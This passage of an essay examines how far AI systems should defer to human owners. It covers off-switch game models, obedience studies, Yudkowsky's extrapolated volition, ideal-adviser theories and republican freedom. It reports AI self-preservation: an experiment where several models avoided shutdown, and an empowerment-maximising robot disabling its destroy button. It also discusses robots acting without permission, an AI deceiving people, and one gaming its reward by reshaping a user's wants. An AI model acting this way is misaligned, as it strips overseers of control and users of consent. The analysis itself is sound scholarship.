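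One reply is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners do no paid work, but they vote, own property and get much of what they want from governments. Citizens could likewise tax or own the companies that run AI systems. If those systems served their users faithfully, users could also ask them whether people were losing influence and how to stop it.

The reply shows that the outcome isn't inevitable. But pensioners rely on laws that working people enforce, and they have working children who expect to be old themselves. Faithful advice would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an honest chatbot tells Ruth that if every theatre replaces its staff with AI, audiences and artists will eventually lose any say in what appears on stage. She may believe it and still have to cut staff this year, because the theatre across the road has halved its ticket prices. Only a rule that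 binds both theatres would help, and it would be easier to pass while theatres and the government still need people.

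## The robot that infers its owner's preferences

A better judge may also have to decide whether to defer. Suppose Ruth buys a household robot that, unlike Omar, wants only what she wants, and that sometimes knows better than she does how to get it. The robot is about to clear out her attic when she reaches for its off switch. Should the robot let her turn it off?

In a radio talk in 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell and three colleagues asked when a loyal machine would let people switch it off.

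### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a game between a robot and its owner. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can tell the owner its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the owner by her own preferences, but it is uncertain what those are.

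Suppose clearing the attic is worth +10 to Ruth with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth zero. If $p$ is 0.6, acting without asking is worth $6 - 4 = 2$ on average. If the robot asks and waits for her answer, and Ruth never makes mistakes, she lets it go ahead only when the result is worth +10 to her, so waiting is worth 6 on average.

Now suppose Ruth gets it wrong at a rate $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

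$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

which is more than 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4. In general, waiting is worth $10p - 10e$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$. So when $p$ is above one half, the robot should wait exactly when

$$e < 1 - p$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the robot is wrong if it acts. The robot should therefore defer to Ruth exactly when she makes mistakes less often than it would. She should have used the same rule with her pension adviser, whom she overrode in cases where he was right more often than she was.

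| Chance that the plan is good | Acting unasked | Waiting for a faultless owner | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the owner allows exactly those actions that are good for her, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. This is true even if the robot is very confident, because such an owner will stop it only when it should stop.

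The result depends on the robot treating Ruth's use of the switch as evidence about what the action is worth to her. If she pressed it at random, $e$ would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth only 1 when $p$ is 0.6. The robot would then have as much reason to prevent her from switching it off as to prevent a power cut. The result also depends on the robot being unsure what the action is worth to her. If it were certain, it would have no reason to wait for an owner who might make a mistake.

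### Owners who make mistakes

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The off-switch game represents this with a "noisily rational" owner, who allows an action worth $U$ to her with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. With a $\beta$ of 5, she allows an action worth +10 about 88% of the time, but one worth +1 only 55% of the time.

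Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a robot should wait for an owner like this. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The less certain the robot is about an action's value, the more mistakes it should tolerate from its owner. Suppose it expects clearing the attic to be worth 10 to Ruth, with a standard deviation of 10. It should wait for her decision as long as $\beta$ is at most 5. At that limit, she decides wrongly about 12% of the time when an action is worth 10 or −10 to her. If the standard deviation is 20, the robot should wait as long as $\beta$ is at most 20, where she gets such decisions wrong about 38% of the time.

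These formulas need assumptions that few real owners will meet exactly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and this pattern of mistakes typically unrealistic and gives a solution for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the owner's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

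A robot should sometimes act without waiting for a person's approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

A robot could reach the same conclusion about an adult owner if it were overconfident. Suppose the robot assigns a 99% probability to Ruth wanting the attic cleared, when its evidence supports only 50%, and Ruth makes mistakes 2% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.7, so it acts. Given the evidence, acting is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 4.8. Ruth most needs the switch when the robot is confident and wrong, but its confidence then gives it the least reason to let her use it.

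Designers can't solve this by making robots as unsure as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who exaggerated the robot's uncertainty, the robot became more inclined to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. It did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They also point out that the owner is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

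In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two more reasons why a loyal robot might not wait. One is that when a robot is already confident, even a small chance of misunderstanding its owner can make asking a mistake. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5, because Alice will say no in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. But if Rob mishears her answer one time in 50, asking is worth only about 39.7, which is less than booking without asking.

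His other reason is that the robot might not value information. The argument for waiting resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. It can fail for a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as some people might want a machine to do.

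### Orders and the preferences behind them

A robot that has worked for Ruth for a while may conclude from her past orders that her latest one is a mistake. Suppose she asks for either coffee or tea each morning. She always prefers the same drink, but because she is half asleep, she asks for the wrong one 20% of the time. If the robot always obeys, it brings the right drink 80% of the time.

The robot could instead work out which drink she prefers. If it starts with no idea and her first ten orders are eight coffees and two teas, the odds that she prefers coffee are $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1. On the eleventh morning she asks for tea, which lowers the odds only to 1,024 to 1, so the robot brings coffee. If she has had the same preference all along, it will almost certainly be right.

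*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a general version of this. The owner gives a series of orders, and the robot decides each time whether to follow them. She is noisily rational, meaning that the better an action is for her, the more likely she is to order it. The robot knows what each action involves but not how much she cares about each aspect of it, and her orders are evidence about that. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is how much better off she is, on average, than if it had followed every order.

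An obedient robot has no autonomy advantage, because it repeats all its owner's mistakes. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it is blindly obedient if and only if its owner is perfectly rational. As the best possible robot learns its owner's preferences, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones available. In the example of Ruth's coffee, it would end up following about 80% of her orders.

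In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features that the owner might care about. It estimated which preferences had most likely produced the owner's orders, then chose the action that best suited them. It soon did better than an obedient robot, and its advantage grew as its obedience fell. A more erratic owner eventually had more to gain from a disobedient robot, but the robot took longer to learn what she wanted.

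How a robot estimates its owner's preferences affects how obedient it is at first. The robot in these simulations follows a first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. A robot that also starts with a view of what owners usually want may ignore even a reasonable first order, so the first method is more cautious. With the first method, the robot's actions also stay the same if it misjudges how erratic a noisily rational owner is, whereas the theoretically best robot's actions may change.

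### When the robot's model leaves something out

These results assume that the robot knows everything its owner might care about. Suppose Ruth sends it out for bread every week, and it judges loaves only by price and taste.

| | Cheapness | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket loaf | +1 | +1 |
| Nina's loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Station kiosk loaf | −1 | −1 |

Ruth always asks for Nina's loaf because Nina is her sister. The robot considers only price and taste, and no way of weighing the two ranks Nina's loaf above both of the other loaves, even if the robot assumes that Ruth likes expensive, bad bread. It therefore has to treat each order as a mistake, and it never buys the loaf she asks for. If it also considered who baked the bread, it could learn what she wants in a few weeks.

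Milli and colleagues tested this kind of omission by removing features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and the owner could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right model and still eventually gained the full advantage over a blindly obedient one. So a designer who isn't sure whether people care about something should include it in the model.

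They also suggested a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are, and checks how many of them it would have obeyed if each had been the first order it received. If its model is good, it would have obeyed nearly all of them. If it would have obeyed fewer, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the test can detect only missing features that affect the first ten orders. If Nina opened her bakery after the tenth order, the robot might already have stopped obeying.

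Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. That seems right, partly because a person's mistaken order is easier to correct than a robot's mistaken model of her. If Ruth asks for the wrong drink, she gets it once and can ask for another, whereas a robot with the wrong model of her will make the same mistake every time, and telling it so may not help.

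Even the coffee robot can fail in this way. The model assumes that Ruth's preferences never change, so the robot cannot tell a slip from a change of mind. If she stops liking coffee, she will have to ask for tea about six more times than she asks for coffee before the evidence is evenly balanced, though she might reasonably feel that one request should have been enough.

### When the robot knows things its owner does not

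In the original game, the owner knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information the other lacks. In its example, a computer user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the user and assistant can't tell each other what they know.

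| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only when it has the new code. This is a reasonable risk because the old code can do little harm. A loyal assistant with a perfectly rational user may therefore do best by sometimes not asking.

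Garber and colleagues also show that if one side knows everything the other side knows, it can make all the decisions without loss. So a robot that knew everything Ruth knew would never need to ask her. This is close to the original argument for deferring to a better judge, except that here the robot concludes for Ruth that she should defer.

Giving the owner more information can make the robot ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask a user who knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, it should ask about only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user makes fewer decisions. Letting the two exchange a few messages can have the same effect.

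If the robot can give Ruth all its information, however, it can let her make every decision without worse results. That would be an attractive way to keep her in charge, but it works only if she can understand all of the information and reason perfectly about it. This becomes less likely as the robot gains information.

Agrawal and colleagues found that robots that would each wait for their owner's permission when alone may not do so as a group. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group waits whenever each robot would alone. In several cases where the values combined differently, some robots did better by acting without permission.

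### A robot that protects its owner's options

All these robots try to work out what their owner wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one that doesn't try. It keeps people able to pursue a wide range of possible goals, whichever ones they turn out to have. If $C_g$ is a person's chance of achieving goal $g$, reduced if it will take a long time, her power is

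$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

with the exponent they recommend. If Ruth can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals she chooses, she has 3 bits of power. If she has only a 50% chance of achieving whichever she chooses, she has 1 bit. When several people are involved, the robot gives most weight to those with the least power.

Such a robot would ask for confirmation and then obey. In one example, where the owner gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it acts after she has given an order and confirmed it once. On the eleventh morning it would ask Ruth whether she really wanted tea, and if she said yes, it would bring her tea. That seems better than obeying without asking or bringing her coffee despite her order.

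How the robot treats its own off switch is more worrying. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham found that the robot would usually let its owner pause it but would disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently reduce what she could do. The robot might also disable the pause button if its help increased her power enough. So the more Ruth depended on the robot, the less likely it might be to let her stop it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could discourage dependence by making the robot assume a small chance that it will one day start acting randomly or even acting to reduce people's power.

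They also acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve their goals. They leave open whether this would be undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased people's power by the authors' measure. But a robot that deceives Ruth about Nina makes it harder for Ruth to choose her goals sensibly, even if she can achieve more of them. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they gave the "cautious assessment" that this kind of goal might be safer than directly maximising what people want. Their 2026 results come from small mathematical models, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach.

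### What the payoffs leave out

In the off-switch game, clearing the attic is worth the same to Ruth whether she approves it or the robot goes ahead without her. The final value of choosing for herself, $f$, is therefore zero. If her making the decision is worth $f$ in itself, the robot should wait when

$$e < 1 - p + \frac{f}{10}$$

where $e$ is again her error rate. If $p$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 1, the robot should let her decide as long as she makes mistakes less than 50% of the time, even though it would be wrong only 40% of the time. Heitzig and Potham's robot would also leave many decisions to her, but because it wants to keep her goals within reach, not because deciding is good for her in itself.

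Consent is harder to add, because it isn't just another benefit. Suppose Ruth tells the robot never to touch the attic, but it still estimates a 95% chance that she would be pleased if it cleared the space. In the off-switch game, her refusal matters only as evidence of what she would like. But the attic is hers, and a good prediction doesn't give the robot the right to clear it. Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies here too.

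Consent can also justify disobedience. If Ruth tells the robot to refuse any online purchase she requests after midnight, it respects her wishes by refusing one at 1 a.m., much as Nina's doctors do when they follow her directive. Without that instruction, the same refusal would be paternalism. These models score both refusals the same if Ruth ends up equally well off. They also treat the toddler and an adult alike if both are equally poor judges of driving, although the adult has a claim to decide where she goes and the toddler doesn't.

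A robot might also obey an order for reasons other than what it learns from the order about its owner's preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, distinguishes what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given a request. His example is his dog, which drops something when he tells it to. The dog would rather eat the thing, but if asked, it would rather drop it. He also notes that one of an artificial agent's goals might be to respect human preferences. Such a robot could be sure that Ruth would be happier with an empty attic and still leave the attic alone because she had said no.

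Some evidence suggests that instructions can have this effect on real systems. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. The task was harmless, so the experiment is weak evidence of how these models would behave if more were at stake.

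A robot that obeys out of respect would sometimes carry out orders it rightly thinks are mistakes. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem already greatly reduce performance. Ruth might accept some loss of performance for a robot that accepts being told no, but she would probably not want it to obey a toddler who told it to stop the car on a motorway.

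## An AI told to do what people would want if they knew more

Ruth's robot tried to work out preferences she already had, even when her orders expressed them badly. A machine that went further would work out what she would want if she learned more and thought harder, and pursue that. Unlike Ruth's pilot, who never chooses the destination, it would choose her goals as well as how to achieve them.

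### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal of this kind is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's "decision", and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred really wants box B. A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look in both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake.

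Other volitions are harder to work out. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the volition incomprehensible. A volition can also be unpredictable ("spread") or contradict itself ("muddle"), as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

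Yudkowsky thought that people should extrapolate each other's wishes only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. But he thought different precautions applied to a superintelligent AI. He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie warning Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granting it because Fred insisted.

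The AI he proposed would model the minds of everyone alive and predict what they would want after four changes.

| Change | Illustration |
|---|---|
| They know more | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B |
| They think faster | Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana sees that three ropes and a teddy bear would do |
| They are more the people they wish they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan |
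| They have grown up further together | People influence one another as they develop, rather than each growing up alone in a padded cell |

The AI would consider everyone's wishes because Yudkowsky thought programmers deserved no more say than anyone else. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI and worrying that they would get it wrong. He would want them to distrust their present selves and consult the whole world's extrapolated wishes, so he followed the same advice. He decided against a separate AI for each person's volition because people who start with a collective system can choose to move to individual ones, but not the other way round.

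### When people diverge

The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, taking into account how strong and clear those wishes were as well as how many people shared them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where people's future choices were unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open. If the whole prediction became too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down.

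Yudkowsky was still revising the plan as he wrote. He came to suspect that rules requiring compromise would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, and that most of these rules belonged in a later system. The first AI's main job would be to find out what system people would want to replace it with.

He also admitted that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it.

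### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason for leaving such questions to a machine. He argued that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than people's on most topics, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He called this the principle of epistemic deference. Ruth reasons the same way when she trusts a surveyor about a crack in the wall, but Bostrom applies the reasoning to most topics.

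The principle concerns beliefs, so it applies to ends only if there are truths about ends. If there is a fact about whether solitude is good for Ruth, a superintelligence would probably know it better than she does. But if the answer is partly up to her, it can at best predict what she will decide.

Ruth would also need to know that the machine was telling her what it believed. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, compares this problem with a debate about God. Sceptical theists think God knows so much more than people do that people can't infer that an evil is pointless from the fact that it looks pointless to them. A similar gap between people and a machine would make it hard to infer good aims from good behaviour, since a machine with bad aims might behave well until nobody could stop it. As the machine's knowledge grew further beyond Ruth's, she would have more reason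 to believe an honest answer but would find it harder to tell whether the answer was honest.

### Railton's better-informed self

In the 1980s, Peter Railton had already proposed an account of what such a machine might get right. As Loeb (1995) quotes him, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

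The wording matters because a fully informed person has different needs. If Ruth knew everything, she wouldn't want to look up a bus timetable, but the actual Ruth should still look it up. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that, to avoid this kind of mistake, Railton asks what the informed person would want for the uninformed one.

*Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises a further question, modelled on one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something good for Ruth because her informed self would choose it, or would her informed self choose it because it is good for her? The philosopher David Enoch thinks that only the second answer gives a good reason to consult an informed self. People change a watch's battery so that it shows the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no reason to change a flat battery.

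Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information is useful even if what people want determines what is good. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best might rinse her mouth between flavours. She does this so that her preference responds to the ice cream rather than to the toothpaste she used earlier, not to discover which flavour is best independently of her tastes. This is a good reason to correct factual mistakes, but it gives less support to changing people's characters, which Yudkowsky's third and fourth changes might do.

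### Three answers for Omar

Suppose an opera house offers Omar a job running its workshops, and he asks an AI whether to take it. He wants to accept because he expects to build enormous sets, but the AI knows that the job is mostly budget meetings. If Omar knew this, he would want to stay at Ruth's theatre and keep working 70 hours a week. Those hours will probably damage his health, and he has already lost most of his friends because of them. Suppose he would still want to work them even if he could vividly imagine the consequences.

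An AI that served Omar's present wants would help him take the job, while one that served his informed wants would help him stay and keep working long hours. His interests depend on what makes a life go well. On Railton's account, a life of long hours in his current job is good for him if the informed Omar wants it for himself. But if health and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them, Omar should stay and work less.

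Even theories that define a person's good by his informed wants have to exclude some of those wants. Omar might want to give his brother a kidney, and still want to if he knew everything about the operation, although it would do him no good. Sobel notes that such theories usually allow for this kind of self-sacrifice, but that it has proved difficult to say which wants count. An AI that followed Omar's volition would help him donate the kidney, while one that served only his interests might try to talk him out of it.

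### Objections to the ideal adviser

Sobel had earlier been one of the main critics of full information, calling the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare all the lives open to Omar, an adviser would have to know what each was like from the inside. But someone who remembers running an opera workshop can't experience the contentment of a man who has never considered leaving home. Sobel imagines an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and finally gets all the memories back. He might have loved several of the lives while living them, and it isn't clear why his opinion at the end should count for more than his opinions along the way. The experience might also drive him mad, or make an ordinary life look so limited that he thought Omar would be better off dead.

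The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) has a related objection to these theories, which she calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but living either of those lives changes what she can appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no stable character from which to prefer one.

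Rosati also argues that the adviser may have changed too much to speak for the person he advises. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser has to empathise with them, and he may then want her to be kinder. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what he wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would want her to.

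Norlin replies that a theory could use less information, such as only what the person is capable of knowing. That adviser would be much more like her. But Loeb argues that if an adviser knew only the science of the day, a person's good would depend implausibly on when she lived. On that view, smoking might have been good for someone who enjoyed it in 1920 but bad for her granddaughter.

Sarch (2010) disputes Rosati's assumption that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments for the assumption and concludes that none of them works. If he is right, being kinder might be good for the tactless woman even if she could never care about kindness. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, accepts more of Rosati's view but counts a person's ideals among her motives. On this account, if the woman wishes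 she were kinder, the adviser is appealing to something she already cares about. Yudkowsky's third change works similarly.

There may also be no single answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument, suggests that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for him. That would make it hard to rank every possible life, but an AI could still give useful advice. Suppose it models 100 versions of Omar, who learn the same facts in different orders. If 98 of them would regret signing the opera contract without reading the job description, the AI should get him to read it. If they then split 52 to 48 on whether to take the job, the AI has no good reason to choose for him.

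This reply helps Yudkowsky more than Railton, because Yudkowsky needed a method accurate enough to act on, while Railton needed an account of what a person's good is. Yudkowsky also planned from the start for versions that disagreed. Even so, his method would have to make far better predictions than today's patient preference predictors, which often get a single medical choice wrong.

### A judge that changes what it measures

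People's wants depend partly on what they have been able to get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to expect little and report being fairly satisfied. An AI that served only their present wants might leave them poor or oppressed.

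Asking what people would want if they knew more could correct some of this, but learning also creates new wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a large random pattern will develop in a mathematical game. An education that turned the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist would not necessarily reveal what he had wanted all along.

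An AI that talks to people can also change their wants on purpose. Suppose Omar would like to build ten large sets a year, the theatre can afford four, and a company rewards an AI for closing the gap. Adding $a$ sets costs the AI $ka^2$ in effort, and persuading Omar to want $b$ fewer costs it $b^2$. The cheapest way to close the gap satisfies

$$\frac{b}{a} = k$$

If $k$ is 5, the AI gets the theatre to build one more set and persuades Omar to want five fewer. He now wants five sets and gets five, so the AI gets the maximum score, mostly by changing what Omar wants.

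The company could instead score the AI by what Omar wanted before he used it. That would remove the AI's incentive to change his mind, but it would also remove any reward for serving him better once he had learned something. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem in his own proposal. The AI was supposed to predict what people would value, but its actions would help determine what they came to value, and he was still wondering how to avoid an infinite regress.

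Some choices change the person who makes them, even when nobody is manipulating her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say they love it and that no human can understand what it is like. They may be sincere, but they now have a vampire's tastes. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because people can't know in advance what it will be like for them and it may change what they care about most.

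Suppose an AI steers Omar towards fatherhood and he is later glad of it. He might have been just as glad if it had steered him away, in which case his gladness would be poor evidence that the AI had chosen better than he would have. The AI might know that one path would make him miserable, and that would be worth hearing. But if each path would suit the person he became by taking it, more information about what he wants now may not settle which is better, and the AI may have no advantage over him. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become, which Omar can answer himself.

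### Discovering a want or creating it

One test is whether the same method could have led the person to want the opposite. Suppose an AI presents the best case for taking the opera job to 100 people like Omar, and the best case for staying to another 100. If 85 people in the first group want to take the job and 15 in the second do, the AI's choice of case made a difference of 70 percentage points. If the figures are 55 and 50, the difference is only 5 points, and people's decisions depend mostly on something other than which case they heard.

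This measures influence, which isn't always objectionable. Most people love the town they grew up in and would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and nobody thinks their affection is fake. Influence matters more in Omar's case because the AI claims to report what he wants, and its report is worth very little if it can produce either answer.

Another test is whether the want lasts after the pressure stops. Elster thought that wants people had adapted to their circumstances would tend to reverse if the circumstances did, whereas wants based on learning would last. If Omar stops wanting big sets because the theatre is poor, and wants them again when it gets a grant, he probably never lost his taste for them. But an addiction can outlast its cause, so someone may still have created a want that lasts.

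The philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether a person would object if he understood how he had come to want something. Omar might be annoyed to learn that the AI had shown him only pictures of ugly large sets. This test catches crude manipulation, but an AI good enough at shaping wants could also shape what Omar objected to. Someone else should therefore run the test, ideally with a record of what Omar said before he used the AI.

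The tests work best when there is already a fact to discover, such as whether Omar enjoys meetings. Before he has a child, there may be no fact about whether he prefers life with or without one, so an AI that claims to have found his preference has probably made a choice for him.

### Can an idealised self consent?

Suppose the AI correctly predicts that a fully informed Omar would turn down the opera job. If it declined the offer for him and he complained, it could tell him that he would have agreed if he had known more, but he still didn't agree. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same objection to political theories that rely on an imaginary agreement, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

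Hypothetical consent, or what someone would have agreed to, still matters when nobody can ask them. When Martin was unconscious, his likely wishes were a good reason to choose one treatment over another. Enoch explains this by distinguishing two things people value in autonomy. One is having the final say, which only actual consent can respect. The other is living a life that fits one's deepest commitments, which hypothetical consent can help to protect. Hypothetical consent can therefore sometimes justify a decision, even though it doesn't show that the person made the decision.

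It is much weaker when the person is awake and says no. Omar's consent is needed partly so that he may refuse for reasons a wiser man would reject. If his refusal counted only when his informed self agreed with it, he would have no power to refuse. Under Raz's independence condition, the choice would probably be his anyway, since it concerns his career.

Yudkowsky wrote that his AI would have "no moral authority" and that nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. He didn't claim that people would have consented to it. He thought of it as emergency help, and hoped it would set a few background rules and leave people to run their own lives. But he gave people's present decisions only some weight, and a prediction that they would later be horrified could outweigh those decisions. He also guessed that the AI would do harm by arguing with people or showing them its reasoning, because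 they should develop their own philosophies. Hiding the reasoning may help them do so, but it would also prevent them from checking whether the AI had predicted them correctly.

Fred's helper could avoid the problem by opening both boxes, and Fred would then ask for box B himself. At short distances, an AI can usually get actual consent in the same way. At long distances it can't, because the person would not understand what he was agreeing to. An AI most needs his idealised self to consent for him in these cases, when he also has the least reason to accept that self as his own.

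Omar could actually consent to a limited version of this. He might tell the AI to turn down any contract he would refuse if he understood the small print, and to ask him about everything else. The AI would then follow his informed wants because he had asked it to, and he could change his mind the next day, even for a bad reason.

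## Rule by a benevolent superintelligence

Omar can cancel his instructions to the AI whenever he likes. Suppose instead that a superintelligent AI governs the country where he and Ruth live, and nobody can remove it. It knows what is good for them better than they do, and it wishes them well. The hospitals have no waiting lists, Ruth's theatre is full every night, and she can stage any play she likes, including ones that mock the AI.

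### What makes a master

Philip Pettit would say that Ruth is not free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism, the tradition he draws on equated freedom with having no one stand over you, not "even a benevolent and protective despot". In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

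A master's capacity to interfere is enough to make someone unfree, even if the master never uses it. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases, but which still goes only where the rider is content for it to go. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, makes the same point about a slave, who is unfree however much latitude the master allows. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that a slave who expects his master to step in will probably do what the master wants without being told, so the master can control him without ever interfering.

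Interference is "arbitrary" here if it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, and nothing forces that person to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them. It need not be random or foolish. Ruth may hate a new tax, but it is not arbitrary if officials have to follow a published law, she can challenge her bill, and voters can dismiss the government. For Pettit, someone who acts on his own view of what is good for Ruth and ignores hers dominates her, even if he is kind.

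The last part of the definition allows for degrees. A landlord who can evict Ruth at will dominates her in her choice of where to live, but not in her choice of religion.

Being able to contest a decision matters because even a sincere ruler can misread people's interests. If Ruth can object and get a decision changed, the ruler has to consider her view. But her objections force the ruler to do this only if ignoring them has consequences, the most important of which is removal from power.

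### Sparrow's argument

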